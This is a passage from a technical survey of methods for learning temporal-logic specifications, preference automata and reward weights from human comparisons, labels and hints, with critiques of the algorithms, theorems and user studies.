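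REMAP also assumes that the teacher ranks sequences by the output at the final step, whereas most people would consider the whole sequence. If a machine outputs 1 on delivery and 0 afterwards, the teacher has to prefer a sequence that ends with the delivery to the same sequence with one idle step added. *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) extends the approach to teachers who rank by the sum, discounted sum or product of the outputs. Two sequences with equal sums need not have the same individual outputs, because $1+2$ equals $3+0$. So the paper's algorithm, QUINTIC, has to guess which variables are equal and backtrack when a guess fails, and it may have to submit many concrete machines to the teacher.

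### Learning an ordering of goals

Both approaches so far need an absolute judgement, either a label or a value. In *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rahmani and Fu (2025) learn from comparisons alone, but they get a less specific output, a set of goals and a person's ranking of them.

Their main example is a robot bee that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its battery is limited, and rain or a bird can hold it up, so it may not manage everything. A user has four kinds of outcome in mind:

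- $p_1$: tulips first, then at least one other type;
- $p_2$: two types, starting with daisies or orchids;
- $p_3$: only tulips;
- $p_4$: nothing, only daisies or only orchids.

The user likes $p_1$ best and $p_4$ least, and considers $p_2$ and $p_3$ incomparable. The learner knows neither the four goals nor their order.

The output is a preference automaton, which is a DFA whose states have ranks instead of being accepting or rejecting, with a partial order on the ranks, so some ranks may be incomparable. To compare two traces, one runs both through the automaton and compares the ranks of their final states. The bee's automaton needs six states. Three of them (nothing yet, only daisies, only orchids) share the rank $p_4$ but must be separate because the same next flower can lead to different goals from each.

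Rahmani and Fu proved that deciding whether a preference automaton with at most $k$ states fits a given set of comparisons is NP-complete, so finding the smallest one is hard. Part of their proof converts labelled traces into comparisons in which all positive traces are equally good, all negative traces are equally good, and every positive trace is better than every negative one. A fast general method for comparisons would therefore also solve the same problem for labelled traces, which was already known to be hard.

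Their algorithm is fast because it does not guarantee the smallest automaton for every dataset. It works as follows:

1. Group traces that the person called equally good, directly or through a chain of such answers. Each group becomes a rank.
2. Order the ranks using the strict preferences and whatever follows from them by transitivity.
3. Build a tree of all the traces and their beginnings. Traces in the data have ranks, and other nodes start without one.
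4. Go through the nodes in a fixed order, and try to merge each with an earlier one. A merge also forces the nodes that follow on the same next step to merge. If two nodes with different ranks would have to merge, undo the whole merge and try the next candidate.

In one small example with the letters $a$ and $b$, the traces $a$ and $aa$ have different ranks. Merging the start node with $a$ would also merge $a$ and $aa$, so the algorithm rejects that merge, but it can merge the start node with $aa$. The algorithm eventually reduces 15 nodes to four states, which record whether the numbers of $a$s and $b$s so far are each odd or even.

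Rahmani and Fu proved that this procedure recovers the true automaton, in its smallest form and in polynomial time, if the data form a characteristic sample. Such a sample has to meet four conditions:

- the traces exercise every transition of the true automaton;
- for any two states that the algorithm might wrongly merge, the data contain continuations that lead to different ranks;
- some trace in the data ends in every state;
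- the answers, extended by transitivity, give the correct relation between every two traces in the data.

The conditions refer to the true automaton, so a user who does not know it cannot check them. The last condition is especially demanding. If two traces have the same rank but no chain of "equally good" answers connects them, the algorithm gives them different ranks.

The experiment on the bee shows how often random data meet these conditions. Rahmani and Fu generated random traces and had a program compare each one with a third or a half of the others. They repeated this ten times for each number of traces:

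| Traces | Correct automata, comparing with a third | Correct automata, comparing with half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 |
| 300 | 3 | 7 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 |
| 500 | 4 | 9 |
| 600 | 8 | 9 |
| 700 | 9 | 10 |

With comparisons to a third of the traces, adding more traces did not reliably help. From 300 traces upward, every sample that failed the test failed only the last condition, so those samples covered enough behaviour but lacked some necessary comparisons. The algorithm sometimes succeeded without a characteristic sample, as with three of the ten samples of 100 traces.

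Comparing each of 200 traces with 100 others takes at least 10,000 answers, so this experiment tests the algorithm but provides little evidence about its use with people. Most of those answers are redundant. With four ranks and consistent answers, a learner could compare each new trace with one representative of each rank found so far, which would take at most 800 comparisons for 200 traces. That is still a lot, and reducing it further would require choosing the traces carefully, much as Roy and Huang choose traces that distinguish between candidate formulas. The method also has no protection against mistakes, so one wrong answer of "equally good" can merge the best rank with the worst.

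### An acceptor, a reward or an ordering

| | Acceptor | Reward machine | Preference automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Shah and colleagues | Hsiung and colleagues | Rahmani and Fu |
| Each state has | a verdict | a number | a rank |
| Learned from | labels, comparisons, counterexamples | comparisons, counterexamples with values | comparisons |
| Incomparable trajectories | possible, but teach nothing | not allowed | part of the output |

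An acceptor suits hard requirements. It specifies which trajectories a planner may use but discards any preference among them, even if the learner used dozens of comparisons to infer the acceptor. A designer who wants both requirements and preferences could learn weights afterwards.

The difference between numbers and ranks matters most when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a reward machine assigns 0 to a bad outcome, 1 to a middling one and 10 to a good one. An even gamble between good and bad is worth 5 on average, so an agent prefers it to a certain middling outcome. If the middling outcome is worth 9 instead, the agent prefers the certain outcome. Both sets of values rank the three outcomes the same way, so a person who has only compared single outcomes has not said whether the agent should gamble. That choice depends entirely on the values that came with the counterexamples or on the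 list of possible values.

A preference automaton does not force a ranking that the preferences don't support, so it may leave two policies unranked. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (2022) uses preference automata to compare policies by a weak-stochastic ordering, in which a better policy has at least as high a chance of reaching each goal or something preferred to it. Suppose one policy gives the bee an even chance of $p_1$ or $p_4$, and another guarantees $p_2$. The first is more likely to achieve $p_1$, while the second is more likely to achieve $p_2$ or better, so the ordering ranks neither above the other. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024) likewise computes most-preferred policies, meaning that no other policy is preferred to them, but there may be several, and someone then has to choose among them.

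An ordering can also reduce the number of labels needed to learn an acceptor. If preferences are membership-respecting, trajectories of the same rank are either all acceptable or all unacceptable, and a rank can be acceptable only if every better rank is too. For the bee, this leaves six possible boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable trajectories. After thousands of comparisons, the learner needs only two or three labels to find the right boundary. It can ask for a label on one trajectory from $p_2$ and one from $p_3$. If both are acceptable, it also needs a label from $p_4$, and if neither is, it needs one from $p_1$.

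## Choosing the next comparison to ask when weights are unknown

Rahmani and Fu needed thousands of comparisons to learn a whole preference automaton. A learner that already has the formula and lacks only its weights can manage with about a dozen if it chooses them well. It would gain almost no information from many comparisons, such as one between D and A when every plausible weighting of the cup robot's formula ranks D above A. In *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle and colleagues built a learner that chooses each comparison based on the answers so far.

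### Keeping a probability for each set of weights

The learner starts with a formula and a set of trajectories that all satisfy it. Every pair of trajectories is a possible question, so the 17 trajectories in each of their driving scenarios gave 136 questions. The procedure is:

1. Draw $M$ sets of positive weights at random, and give each the probability $1/M$.
2. Compute the weighted robustness of every trajectory under every set of weights.
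3. Find the pair with the greatest expected information gain, and ask the person which trajectory they prefer.
4. Update the probability of each set of weights.
5. Stop if one set has reached a probability of 99%, if the budget of questions has run out, or if no pairs remain. Otherwise return to step 3.

The algorithm outputs the most likely set of weights. The published pseudocode joins the conditions for continuing with "or", which would keep the loop running until it reached all three limits, but the accompanying text implies "and". Step 2 happens before the person arrives, so even a complicated formula causes no delay between questions.

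To update the probabilities, the learner needs $P(a\mid q,w)$, the chance that a person with weights $w$ gives answer $a$ to question $q$. It gets this from the Bradley-Terry model, with weighted robustness as the score. If $\gamma$ stands for the questions and answers so far, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each set of weights after answer $a$:

$$P(w\mid\gamma,q,a)=\frac{P(a\mid q,w)\,P(w\mid\gamma)}{\sum_{w'}P(a\mid q,w')\,P(w'\mid\gamma)}.$$

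The information gain of a question is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of the weights is $H(W)=-\sum_w P(w)\log_2P(w)$, in bits, so four equally likely candidates have an entropy of 2 bits. The learner asks

$$q^*=\arg\max_q\Big(H(W\mid\gamma)-\mathbb E_a\big[H(W\mid\gamma,q,a)\big]\Big).$$

This rule comes from Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, who used it for ordinary reward functions. They point out that the same quantity equals

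$$H(a\mid q,\gamma)-\mathbb E_w\big[H(a\mid q,w)\big].$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the person's uncertainty when answering, averaged over the candidate weights. The best questions are therefore ones whose answers the learner cannot predict but the person can give easily.

### What one answer is worth

For the cup robot, suppose the ratio of the shelf weight to the person weight is 1, 2, 4 or 8, with equal probability. A outranks B when the ratio is above 3, so asking about A and B splits the candidates evenly. A fully reliable answer provides 1 bit of information and leaves two candidates.

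If 10% of answers are wrong, the same question gives less information. Each answer still has probability 1/2, so the first term is 1 bit. The second term is the entropy of a 90–10 choice, about 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. After the answer "A over B", the ratios 4 and 8 each have a probability of 45%, and 1 and 2 each have 5%.

The best second question depends on the answer to the first. The table includes the compromise trajectory D and again assumes that 10% of answers are wrong. At a ratio of 2, B and D tie, so the person is equally likely to choose either.

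| Question | Gain if asked first | Gain after "A over B" |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.53 bits | 0.21 bits, if asked again |
| A or D | 0.41 bits | 0.53 bits |
| B or D | 0.37 bits | 0.14 bits |

A or D is the best second question because it separates the two leading candidates, 4 and 8. If the person prefers D, the ratio 4 rises to 75% and the other three fall to about 8% each. (The algorithm never repeats a pair, so the 0.21 bits are out of reach.)

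### How decisive the learner assumes people are

Karagulle and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model instead of assuming a fixed error rate. In this model, people answer more reliably when the two scores are further apart, so the expected information from a question depends on the scale of the scores. With the person weight fixed at 1, A's lead over B under the four ratios is −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. On these raw scores, the first question is expected to give only about 0.013 bits. Multiplying every score by ten raises this to about 0.43 bits.

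Multiplying the outermost weights by a constant changes no ranking, so the researchers can choose the scale freely. They pick a number $u$ between 0 and 0.5 and scale the weights up until every candidate gives its preferred trajectory in every pair a probability of at least $1-u$. This requires a score difference of at least $\ln\frac{1-u}{u}$, which is about 0.58 for $u=0.36$, the value they used with people.

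Under this model, then, people follow their weights at least 64% of the time even on the closest pair, and 99.7% of the time on a pair whose scores differ by ten times as much. The figure for close pairs seems too high, since someone watching two almost identical trajectories might choose at random. One near-tie can also inflate the scale for all the other pairs. No scaling can remove an exact tie, such as the one between B and D at a ratio of 2.

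The number $u$ also appears in their main theorem, which concerns how well the most likely weights fit the answers. Suppose that some candidate matches all $L$ answers. The probability it gives to those answers together is at least $(1-u)^L$. A rival that gets $N$ answers wrong gives them a probability of at most $u^N$. The rival can come out as most likely only if $u^N\ge(1-u)^L$, so the most likely weights agree with the perfect candidate on a share of the questions of at least

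$$1-\frac{\log(1-u)}{\log u}.$$

The bound is 95% for $u=0.1$, 86% for $u=0.2$, about 56% for $u=0.36$ and 0 for $u=0.5$. At $u=0.36$, the most likely weights could get five of 12 answers wrong, which is little better than guessing. The bound also covers only questions the learner has already asked.

The theorem's guarantee can also fail as soon as no candidate fits every answer, which is to be expected when people make mistakes. Karagulle and colleagues state the theorem for whichever candidate matches the most answers, but their proof wrongly treats a candidate that matches all of them as the worst case. Suppose $u=0.36$ and there are three answers. One candidate matches the first two but gives the third a probability of 0.001. Another matches only the third, with probability 0.64, and gives the first two 0.36 each. The second candidate is far more likely (about 0.083 against at most 0.001),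 yet it disagrees with the first on every question.

### Volume removal and maximum regret

Volume removal, an older rule, chooses the question whose answer is expected to remove the most probability from the candidates. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the person the same trajectory twice is an optimal question under this rule. Each answer then has a probability of 1/2 under every candidate, and the rule counts this as removing half the probability, the same as for a question that splits the candidates perfectly. Information gain is 0 bits for the identical pair and 1 bit for the perfect split. In practice, volume removal tends to produce hard questions rather than identical pairs, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people watching a real robot.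 Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the simulated tasks, they also judged the learned behaviour and preferred the behaviour learned with information gain.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, object to both rules because the rules aim to learn the weights, while users care about what the robot does. Different weights often lead to the same best path. If the cup robot can only choose among A, B and D, it will choose A whether the ratio is 6 or 8, so a question that separates 6 from 8 is pointless. Their learner takes pairs of candidate weights, finds the best path for each, and measures how much worse each path would be if the other weights were the true ones. It then asks the user to compare the two paths for which this loss is largest. In simulation it learned good behaviour faster than a competing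 method, but they did not test it with people. The choice between the rules depends on where the robot will use the weights, because a difference that is irrelevant in one room may matter in another. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats learning the weights and learning good behaviour as separate problems, with different rules for each, and proves a regret bound for one of the rules aimed at good behaviour.

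### Why noisy answers weaken the greedy guarantee

The learner is greedy. It picks the best next question without planning the ones after it. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) cites a proof that, if answers are always correct and the $n$ candidates are equally likely, greedy selection needs on average at most $\ln n+1$ times as many questions as the best possible strategy. For 1,000 candidates, that is a factor of about 8.

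The proof relies on diminishing returns. When answers are certain, the greedy rule is equivalent to removing as much probability as possible, and the amount a given question is expected to remove can only shrink as answers come in. Golovin and colleagues call this property adaptive submodularity. With noisy answers, no candidate's probability falls to zero, so questions can't be scored by how much probability they eliminate. The expected fall in entropy does not have diminishing returns. In the cup example, asking about A and D is expected to reduce entropy by 0.41 bits at first, but by 0.53 bits after the person has chosen A over B. A greedy learner can undervalue a question whose main benefit is to make later questions more informative.

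Golovin and colleagues constructed cases where greedy information gain needs more queries than the best strategy, by a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of candidates. In these cases, the aim is to find the right group of candidates. They model noise the same way, by turning each candidate into a group of copies with different wrong answers.

A weaker guarantee holds if the learner fixes its list of questions in advance. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) shows that, under suitable independence assumptions, a greedily chosen list provides at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the information in the best list of the same length. Bıyık and colleagues used the same kind of argument to claim near-optimality for their method, but the argument does not cover their learner, which chooses each question after hearing the previous answer. For the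 same reason, their rule of stopping once no single question is informative enough to justify asking it can end the questioning too early. A pair of questions can still be worthwhile if the first answer shows which question to ask second.

Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the usual guarantee. They note that one based on *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) would be available if the learner could repeat questions, with a gap that depends on how differently the candidates answer. But their algorithm deletes each question after asking it, and a person asked the same question twice may remember their first answer. *Sequential Information Maximization* also identifies cases where greedy selection fails because noise makes the candidates' answers too alike.

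These are worst cases, and a factor of 8 would not have been very reassuring anyway. Experiments are a better way to determine whether greedy selection works for driving preferences.

### Simulated answers

In their first experiment, Karagulle and colleagues picked one of the candidate weightings as the truth, generated error-free answers from it, and counted how many questions the learner needed to reach 99% confidence. They ran this 100 times for each of two scenarios, a car stopping for a pedestrian on a crossing and a car overtaking on a highway.

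| | Pedestrian, information gain | Pedestrian, random | Overtaking, information gain | Overtaking, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median questions | 10 | 25.5 | 10 | 24 |
| Mean questions | 18.1 | 37.0 | 10.4 | 26.1 |
| Standard deviation | 29.8 | 33.6 | 0.7 | 12.7 |
| Runs that found the true weights | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Choosing questions well shortens the process under these conditions. In the pedestrian scenario, however, a few runs took so many questions that the mean number was nearly twice the median.

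The second experiment varied $u$, with a limit of 20 questions. When $u$ was small, meaning that each answer was treated as almost certainly correct, the learned weights matched nearly all the answers they had been fitted to but did poorly on the remaining pairs. Karagulle and colleagues explain that all candidates that fit the answers end up with almost the same probability, so the choice among them is arbitrary. It is unclear why further questions did not break these ties, since the selection rule should favour any pair on which the tied candidates disagree. Values of $u$ between 0.32 and 0.46 worked best and required fewer than 12 questions. Across that range the theoretical bound falls from 66% to 21%, so the theorem gives only a weak guarantee for the settings that generalise well.

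In a third experiment, the simulated person sometimes answered at random. After at most 12 questions, the learner found the true weights in 96% of pedestrian runs and 97% of overtaking runs. This is a mild test, because the random answers occurred only on pairs with similar scores, as the learner's model assumes. Real people also lose concentration on easy questions, or care about things the formula leaves out.

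The most realistic experiment left the true weights out of the candidate set. The learned weights agreed with the true ones on 88% of all pairs in the pedestrian scenario, after an average of 13 questions, and on 83% in the overtaking scenario, after an average of 11. Better questions cannot remove the remaining disagreement, because the learner can only choose among the weights it drew at the start. They also cannot recover a ranking that no weights produce.

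### Eleven people in a driving simulator

In the study with people, professional racing drivers recorded the 17 trajectories for each scenario after receiving simple cues such as "aggressive" or "cautious". The pedestrian formula required the car to stop and to stay at least 2 metres from the pedestrian. Karagulle and colleagues also included limits on acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) only to give the learner more weights to adjust, since any reasonable driver would meet them.

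Eleven participants sat in the simulator's driving seat, watched pairs of trajectories one after the other, and could replay them as often as they liked. They answered at most 12 questions per scenario, which took less than 20 minutes. The researchers discarded one participant's overtaking data, leaving 21 cases. On average, the learned weights matched 94% of the answers used to fit them.

Each participant then answered three validation questions per scenario, which compared the trajectory ranked highest under the learned weights with the lowest-ranked, the middle-ranked and a random one in turn. Participants preferred the top-ranked trajectory 79% of the time (50 of 63 answers). In the 17 cases where the learner had reached 99% confidence, agreement was 86%. In the other four, agreement works out at 50%, so low confidence may be a useful warning, though this rests on 12 answers.

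Three questions give very little evidence about any one person. Learned weights that are right 70% of the time would get all three right about a third of the time, and weights that are right 90% of the time would miss at least one more than a quarter of the time. The 21 cases together are more informative. The learned weights got all three questions right in 12 of them, compared with the two or three expected from guessing. If the 63 answers were independent, the 95% range for the true rate of correct answers would be roughly 68% to 88%. The real uncertainty is larger, because each person contributed up to six answers and the three answers in a case all involve the same top-ranked trajectory.

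The questions also test only whether people like the learned favourite, not whether the other 16 trajectories are in the right order, and choosing between the supposed best and worst should be easy. More importantly, the study did not compare the personal weights with a single ranking for everyone. If most participants liked the same smooth, cautious trajectory, a learner could score well without learning how their preferences differ. Karagulle and colleagues conclude that both the simulations and the human study favour their questions over random ones, but only the simulations included random questions.

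The researchers logged the questions put to six participants. Three were asked to compare trajectories 2 and 10, always in the first half of the session, and none were asked to compare trajectories 0 and 2, which look much alike. Yet the weights learned for one participant ranked trajectory 0 second and trajectory 2 eleventh, and those for another ranked trajectory 2 fifth and trajectory 0 thirteenth. The learner inferred these large differences from other comparisons, and nobody asked the two participants whether the differences were right.

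Another participant's weights ranked a trajectory fourth even though a little added noise was enough to make it violate the traffic rule. The noisy version dropped to last place, as the sign guarantee requires. Karagulle and colleagues present this as a strength of the logical approach. The example also shows that learned preferences can place a trajectory with almost no safety margin near the top of the ranking.

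### Newer methods for choosing questions

The exact solver that Karagulle and colleagues published in 2025 finds better-fitting weights for a fixed set of answers, but it does not choose the questions. Recent work on choosing questions has mostly dealt with ordinary reward functions, and some of it would also apply to the weights in temporal-logic specifications.

The uniform starting probabilities could clearly be improved. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot learns from demonstrations and then works out which features the person neglected. It keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, starts afresh on the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Choosing questions by information gain then focuses them on the neglected features. In simulation, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when questions were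 few. The robot also tells the person which features to concentrate on, and in a user study both changes improved the learned reward. The rewards in this work are weighted sums, so the learner can ignore a feature by dropping its term. When the score is a minimum over clauses, a clause that the person is supposed to ignore may determine the score, so the method would need some adaptation.

A fixed pool of trajectories is another limit, since it may contain no pair that separates the remaining candidates. *CRED* (2026) designs new environments in which the candidate rewards lead to visibly different behaviour. For the cup robot, this could mean moving the shelf. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) addresses the difficulty of sampling when there are very many parameters. It extends information gain to neural networks by tracking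 uncertainty in a small subspace of the network's parameters and updating it after each answer. A formula with a weight for every time step has far fewer parameters than a neural network, but enough that a single batch of random draws may miss the good weights. Updating the candidates during the session, instead of fixing them at the start, would let the learner search more closely around the weights that best fit the answers.

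## Choosing trajectories that separate candidate formulas

When only a formula's weights are unknown, a learner can choose comparisons that separate one set of weights from another. If the formula itself is unknown, the learner can instead ask a person to label a distinguishing trace, which one candidate formula accepts and another rejects. The learner can compute such a trace from the two formulas, so the person never has to look at a formula.

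### Four earlier learners and their teachers

The learner in Camacho and McIlraith's *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic* (2019) asks only equivalence queries, so the teacher has to find the traces that rule out wrong formulas. The learner uses a SAT solver to find a small LTLf formula that fits the examples so far and submits it. If the formula is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample and the learner searches again, allowing a larger formula when nothing of the current size fits. It learned "$p$ until $q$" from seven traces, whereas a set of traces that singles out the smallest equivalent DFA needs 22. The number of examples grew roughly linearly with the size of the formula, although the proven bound is exponential. Formulas above size 8 took much longer to learn.

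The teacher in these tests was a program with access to the target formula. To produce a counterexample, it built automata for "target but not guess" and "guess but not target" and searched them for an accepted trace. An ordinary user can't do that, and neither can the learner, because it lacks the target. But the learner can run the same search on two of its own candidates. Camacho and McIlraith mention this option without pursuing it.

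*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) describes a system called LtlTalk. A user types a command, such as "take one red item from (7,4)", and demonstrates it once in a grid world. Too many formulas fit a single positive example, so LtlTalk generates negative ones by assuming that the user did nothing more elaborate than necessary and stopped as soon as the task was done. The second assumption means that every shorter prefix of the demonstration counts as a failure. A solver then proposes five candidates, favouring short formulas and those whose symbols match the words of the command.

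For the red item, the candidates included picking up one red item, picking up any one item, picking up every red item, and crossing a wet tile before picking up every red item. LtlTalk first showed the robot taking a lone green triangle. The user rejected this, which eliminated "any one item". LtlTalk then showed the robot taking one of two red items without crossing a wet tile. The user accepted this, which left only the correct formula, picking up one red item.

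Over ten tasks with five runs each, LtlTalk found the target in 38 of 50 runs, after an average of 2.4 questions. The target was ranked first in only 15 runs but was among the five candidates in 38, so the questions identified it whenever it was a candidate. LtlTalk found the target in 9 runs without hints from the wording of the command, and in 16 without the assumption that users stop when the task is done.

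Two tasks failed every time because their target formulas were larger than the size limit, but LtlTalk still returned a formula for both. A distinguishing trace always keeps one of the two candidates it compares, so the process ends with a formula even if every candidate was wrong at the start. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) applies the same combination of a description, a few demonstrations and questions to STL.

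In *Active Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Linard and Tůmová (2020) describe a learner that generates signals and queries a running system, rather than a person, about whether each one satisfies the system's specification. According to Roy and Huang, the learner represents its hypothesis as a decision tree and tests it by measuring its distance from the target, receiving a labelled counterexample if the two differ. The evidence that it converges is experimental. A person could label the signals but could hardly measure the distance. KTH's *STL Satisfaction Visualization for Temporal Logic Inference*, a proposal for a master's thesis co-supervised by Linard, suggested drawing the signals so that a human expert could judge them.

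Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, worked with people from the start. Their robot gives each candidate formula a probability and updates it after every demonstration or label. The candidates are conjunctions of clauses about what must never happen, what must eventually happen and in what order. One of their examples has two candidates for setting a table:

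- never place the fork, eventually place the bowl, and do not place the bowl before the plate (30%);
- never place the fork, and eventually place the bowl (70%).

A demonstration of placing the plate, then the bowl, fits both formulas. The update rule then favors the stricter formula by a factor of 2 for each extra clause. Two such demonstrations therefore raise the first candidate's probability from 30% to 63%, and a third raises it to 77%, even if the teacher put the plate down first only out of habit. More demonstrations of the same kind make the robot more confident without giving it any evidence about whether the order matters.

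The robot would do better to place only the bowl and ask whether that was acceptable. At the original probabilities, the predicted chance of a yes is 70%, compared with 0% for any execution with the fork and 100% for plate then bowl. The rule is to perform the execution whose predicted chance of acceptance is closest to 50%. If labels are error-free, asking about that execution also gives the greatest information gain about the formula.

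In simulations with one to six questions, this rule produced beliefs closer to the true formula than the same number of extra demonstrations did. With demonstrations alone, the learner was about as confident but more often wrong. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah also had 27 people teach a real robot to set a table, 15 of them in person and 12 by remote control. Each gave two demonstrations and answered three questions. The robot then set the table three times for each participant and made no mistakes.

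The robot had not always learned the rule, though. Its most likely formula was exactly right for 14 of the 21 people who taught the main task and for two of the six who taught a second task with an optional fork and knife. The robot plans to satisfy as much of its belief over candidate formulas as it can, so it tends to obey rules that may not exist, and this caution is enough to produce a correct table. The study had no comparison group, so the evidence that questions work better than further demonstrations comes only from the simulations.

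### Keeping every small formula

LtlTalk can miss the target because it considers only five candidates. Roy and Huang avoid this by keeping every LTLf formula that fits the labels, up to a chosen size. Their method only requires the teacher to label traces, but a teacher who can give more information may also answer questions in ordinary language.

The size of a formula is the number of nodes in its syntax tree, with a negated proposition counting as one node. So $\mathbf G(p\rightarrow\mathbf F\neg q)$ has size 5. The program starts with the propositions and their negations and combines them into larger formulas. It skips some obvious duplicates, such as $\mathbf{FF}\varphi$, which means the same as $\mathbf F\varphi$. It has to store all the smaller formulas, even those the labels have ruled out, because it builds larger ones from them. For example, $\mathbf F\,\textit{deliver}$ may be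 wrong as a whole specification and still be part of the right one.

After the teacher has labelled a few initial traces, a smallest formula that fits them becomes the hypothesis. The learner then proceeds as follows:

1. Take another surviving formula, called a rival.
2. Search for a trace on which the rival and the hypothesis disagree. If none exists, the two are equivalent, so discard the rival without asking anything.
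3. Otherwise, ask the teacher to label the trace. If the label contradicts the hypothesis, the rival becomes the new hypothesis.
4. Delete every stored candidate that disagrees with the label, and start a new round.
5. When no rival can be told apart from the hypothesis, add the formulas of the next size and continue, up to the size limit.

Step 4 makes the method practical. The learner searches for a trace that separates two formulas, but the label on that trace can eliminate thousands of others. In earlier SAT-based designs, such as Camacho and McIlraith's, the learner solves a new search problem after each counterexample.

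### "$a$ until $b$" against "eventually $b$"

To find a trace that distinguishes two formulas, one can translate both into DFAs and build a combined machine that runs them side by side and accepts a trace when exactly one of them does. Any trace the combined machine accepts distinguishes the formulas, and if it accepts none, they are equivalent.

Roy and Huang usually avoid building whole automata by using formula progression, which rewrites a formula after each step into whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. After a step in which $b$ holds, "eventually $b$" becomes *true*, because nothing is left to do. After any other step, it stays as it was. The rule for "until" is

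$$\text{prog}(\varphi\,\mathbf U\,\psi,\ \sigma)=\text{prog}(\psi,\sigma)\ \vee\ \big(\text{prog}(\varphi,\sigma)\wedge\varphi\,\mathbf U\,\psi\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the set of propositions that hold at the current step. Either $\psi$ takes care of the obligation now, or $\varphi$ holds now and the whole obligation carries over to the next step. So "$a$ until $b$" becomes *true* after a step with $b$, stays the same after a step with only $a$, and becomes *false* after a step with neither.

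The search tries traces in order of length and keeps track of the pair of rewritten formulas:

| Trace so far | $a\,\mathbf U\,b$ becomes | $\mathbf F b$ becomes | If the trace ended here |
|---|---|---|---|
| no steps | $a\,\mathbf U\,b$ | $\mathbf F b$ | both reject |
| $\{a\}$ | $a\,\mathbf U\,b$ | $\mathbf F b$ | same pair as before, so skip it |
| $\{b\}$ or $\{a,b\}$ | *true* | *true* | both accept from now on, so drop it |
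| $\emptyset$ | *false* | $\mathbf F b$ | both reject |
| $\emptyset$, then $\{b\}$ | *false* | *true* | only $\mathbf F b$ accepts |

No shorter trace separates the two formulas. If $a$ means "the cup is upright" and $b$ means "the robot is at the desk", the learner has to ask whether the robot may tilt the cup and then reach the desk. The person can easily answer this without knowing what "until" means in logic.

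The rewritten formulas serve as automaton states, and the search creates only those it reaches. A normal form keeps their number finite, so the search always ends with either a shortest distinguishing trace or a proof that the formulas are equivalent. In the worst case, the number of pairs is doubly exponential in the combined size of the formulas. In practice, most comparisons end before this search starts, because the program first scans a pool of up to 5,000 short traces.

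### The pickup run and the use of hints

The service robot from the start of this reference should follow every pickup with a later delivery and make no other pickup in between. Roy and Huang ran their learner on this target with a simulated teacher. The teacher first accepted a trace with a pickup followed by a delivery, and rejected a single step containing both.

The learner then asked whether anything required was missing. The reply, that the object should be delivered after a pickup, became the formula

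$$h=\mathbf G(\textit{pickup}\rightarrow\mathbf F\,\textit{deliver}).$$

This hint is correct but incomplete. It even permits the one-step trace that the teacher had just rejected, because "eventually" includes the present step, but it still guided the learner's initial search. Later, the learner asked about two pickups followed by one delivery, which its hypothesis permitted. The teacher rejected the trace, and the rival formula, which was the true one, became the hypothesis. The run took 16 labels, including the first two, compared with 20 without the hint.

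Hints come at two levels. At the first, the teacher says what type of problem there is: something forbidden happens, something is missing, the order is wrong, a task is unfinished, or something happens too often or too rarely. Each type corresponds to a family of formulas. At the second, the teacher describes the requirement itself, which someone or something must translate into LTLf. Roy and Huang suggest a language model for this but assume a correct translation and do not test it. (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, in *Learning Automata from Demonstrations, Examples, and Natural Language*, do use language models, to learn DFAs.)

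The learner can use a first-level hint to rank or prune candidate formulas. When ranking, it first compares rivals that resemble the hinted family but keeps all the others. When pruning, it searches only the hinted family and widens the search only if no formula there fits the labels. The learner always uses second-level hints to prune, as in the pickup run.

### When the learner must find the target

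Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of all formulas up to the size limit, and let $N$ be the number of different meanings among them, counting equivalent formulas once. Roy and Huang proved that the learner asks at most $N-1$ questions after the initial labels and ends with a formula equivalent to the target, provided that:

- the target is in $\mathcal H$;
- every label is correct;
- the search finds a distinguishing trace whenever one exists;
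- the learner compares the hypothesis with every rival and does not prune.

The proof relies on two facts: correct labels never eliminate the target, and each question eliminates at least one meaning. The learner stops only when every surviving formula is equivalent to its hypothesis. The target is one of the survivors, so the hypothesis is equivalent to the target.

The bound of $N-1$ is a poor guide to how many labels a learner will need, since $\mathcal H$ can contain millions of formulas. For targets of size 7, the program generated up to 5.1 million formulas, but the runs took 20.9 labels on average and never more than 32. If all 5.1 million had different meanings, a learner that halved the candidates with each label would need about 22. Typical questions therefore seem to split the candidates nearly in half.

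### Formulas that differ only on impossible traces

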